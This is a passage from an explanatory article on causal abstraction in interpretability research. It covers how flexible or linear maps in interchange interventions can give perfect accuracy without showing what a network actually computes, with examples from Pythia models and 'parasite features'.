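Map 1 fits an algorithm that stores a and b separately and compares them later, while map 2 fits one that has already compared them, because map 2's first coordinate is the answer. If hidden activation 1 is the base and 3 is the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 0) under both maps. That is activation 3 under map 1 and activation 2 under map 2, and both activations produce an output of 1, as the algorithms predict. Every other swap also gives the predicted output, so both algorithms have perfect interchange accuracy, although they describe different computations in the layer.

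The same thing can happen in a large network. The map can identify the input from the activation, look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input, and store the value in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map's inverse can return an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable.

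The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Nikolaou and colleagues found that language models give different texts different hidden states, which supports the second assumption, at least if one ignores rounding. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the third can fail in theory, because the final step of a language model may be unable to produce some outputs.

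### Maps that learn the task

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find one. They started with a network that takes two pairs of items and outputs "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. With a linear map, accuracy for an algorithm that evaluates each pair separately dropped sharply at the third layer, which might suggest that the layer no longer holds the result for each pair. With a flexible map, accuracy was almost perfect at every layer, and it was also above 80% when the network had random weights.

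The next experiments used unfinished sentences of the "Mary and John" type, where the next word should be the recipient's name. The proposed variable was the order of the names, which is either A, B, A or A, B, B. In Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, a flexible map reached perfect accuracy even before training, when the models couldn't do the task at all. The map must have learned to do the task itself, using a network that only passed along information about the names. The result is more worrying because these experiments drop the theorem's fifth assumption.

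But flexible maps didn't always succeed. For an algorithm that copies the first item and does everything else later, accuracy stayed near 50%, probably because the map was too small to learn what it needed. The map for the Pythia models also failed when the test sentences had different names from the training sentences. This is good evidence that the map had memorised relations between particular names instead of finding a variable for their order.

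The failure on new names suggests training the map on one set of names, or in one language, and testing it on another, as with a probe. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should matter, and note that their theorem doesn't guarantee it. It also helps to train the same map on a copy of the network with random weights, because if that succeeds, the map can produce the result without anything the network has learned.

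Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a linear map's accuracy rose with the model's performance during training, while an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that realises a causal variable non-linearly, although some small networks trained on artificial tasks do. This makes linear maps a sensible default for language models, but the argument is weaker than it looks because researchers have mostly searched with linear methods. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even linear maps may partly learn the task.

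### A linear map can also mislead

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes how a linear map can connect two features that the network keeps separate. Suppose one unit outputs −3 for a masculine subject and 3 for a feminine one, and no later layer uses it. Another outputs −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and later layers use its sign to choose between "is" and "are". When DAS searches for a direction that carries gender and controls the verb, it returns (0.71, 0.71).

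"The man next to the counter" has the activation (−3, −1), and "the woman next to the counter" has (3, −1). Both lead to "is". Copying the component along the proposed direction from the woman's sentence to the man's gives (0, 2), and the verb changes to "are". The verb changes because the copying carries information about gender from one unit into the other, a connection that exists only during the intervention. The result may look like evidence that the network uses gender to choose the verb's number, but it doesn't show that.

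The researchers used DAS with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, and found such features for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition in language models. Makelov and colleagues (2024) had earlier shown a similar illusion, in which an intervention can imitate a real effect by using parts of the activation that normally don't affect the output. Wu and colleagues replied that using those parts isn't necessarily a problem.

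In the example, two checks expose the false connection. Copying the two units one at a time leaves the verb as "is" both times, because nothing uses the gender unit and the number unit has the same value in both sentences. Swapping between two sentences with feminine subjects also leaves the verb as "is", although the proposed algorithm predicts "are". An analyst who tests only pairs that differ in gender would miss this. In a real network the first check is harder, because the analyst has to separate the part of the direction that distinguishes the inputs from the part that affects the output.
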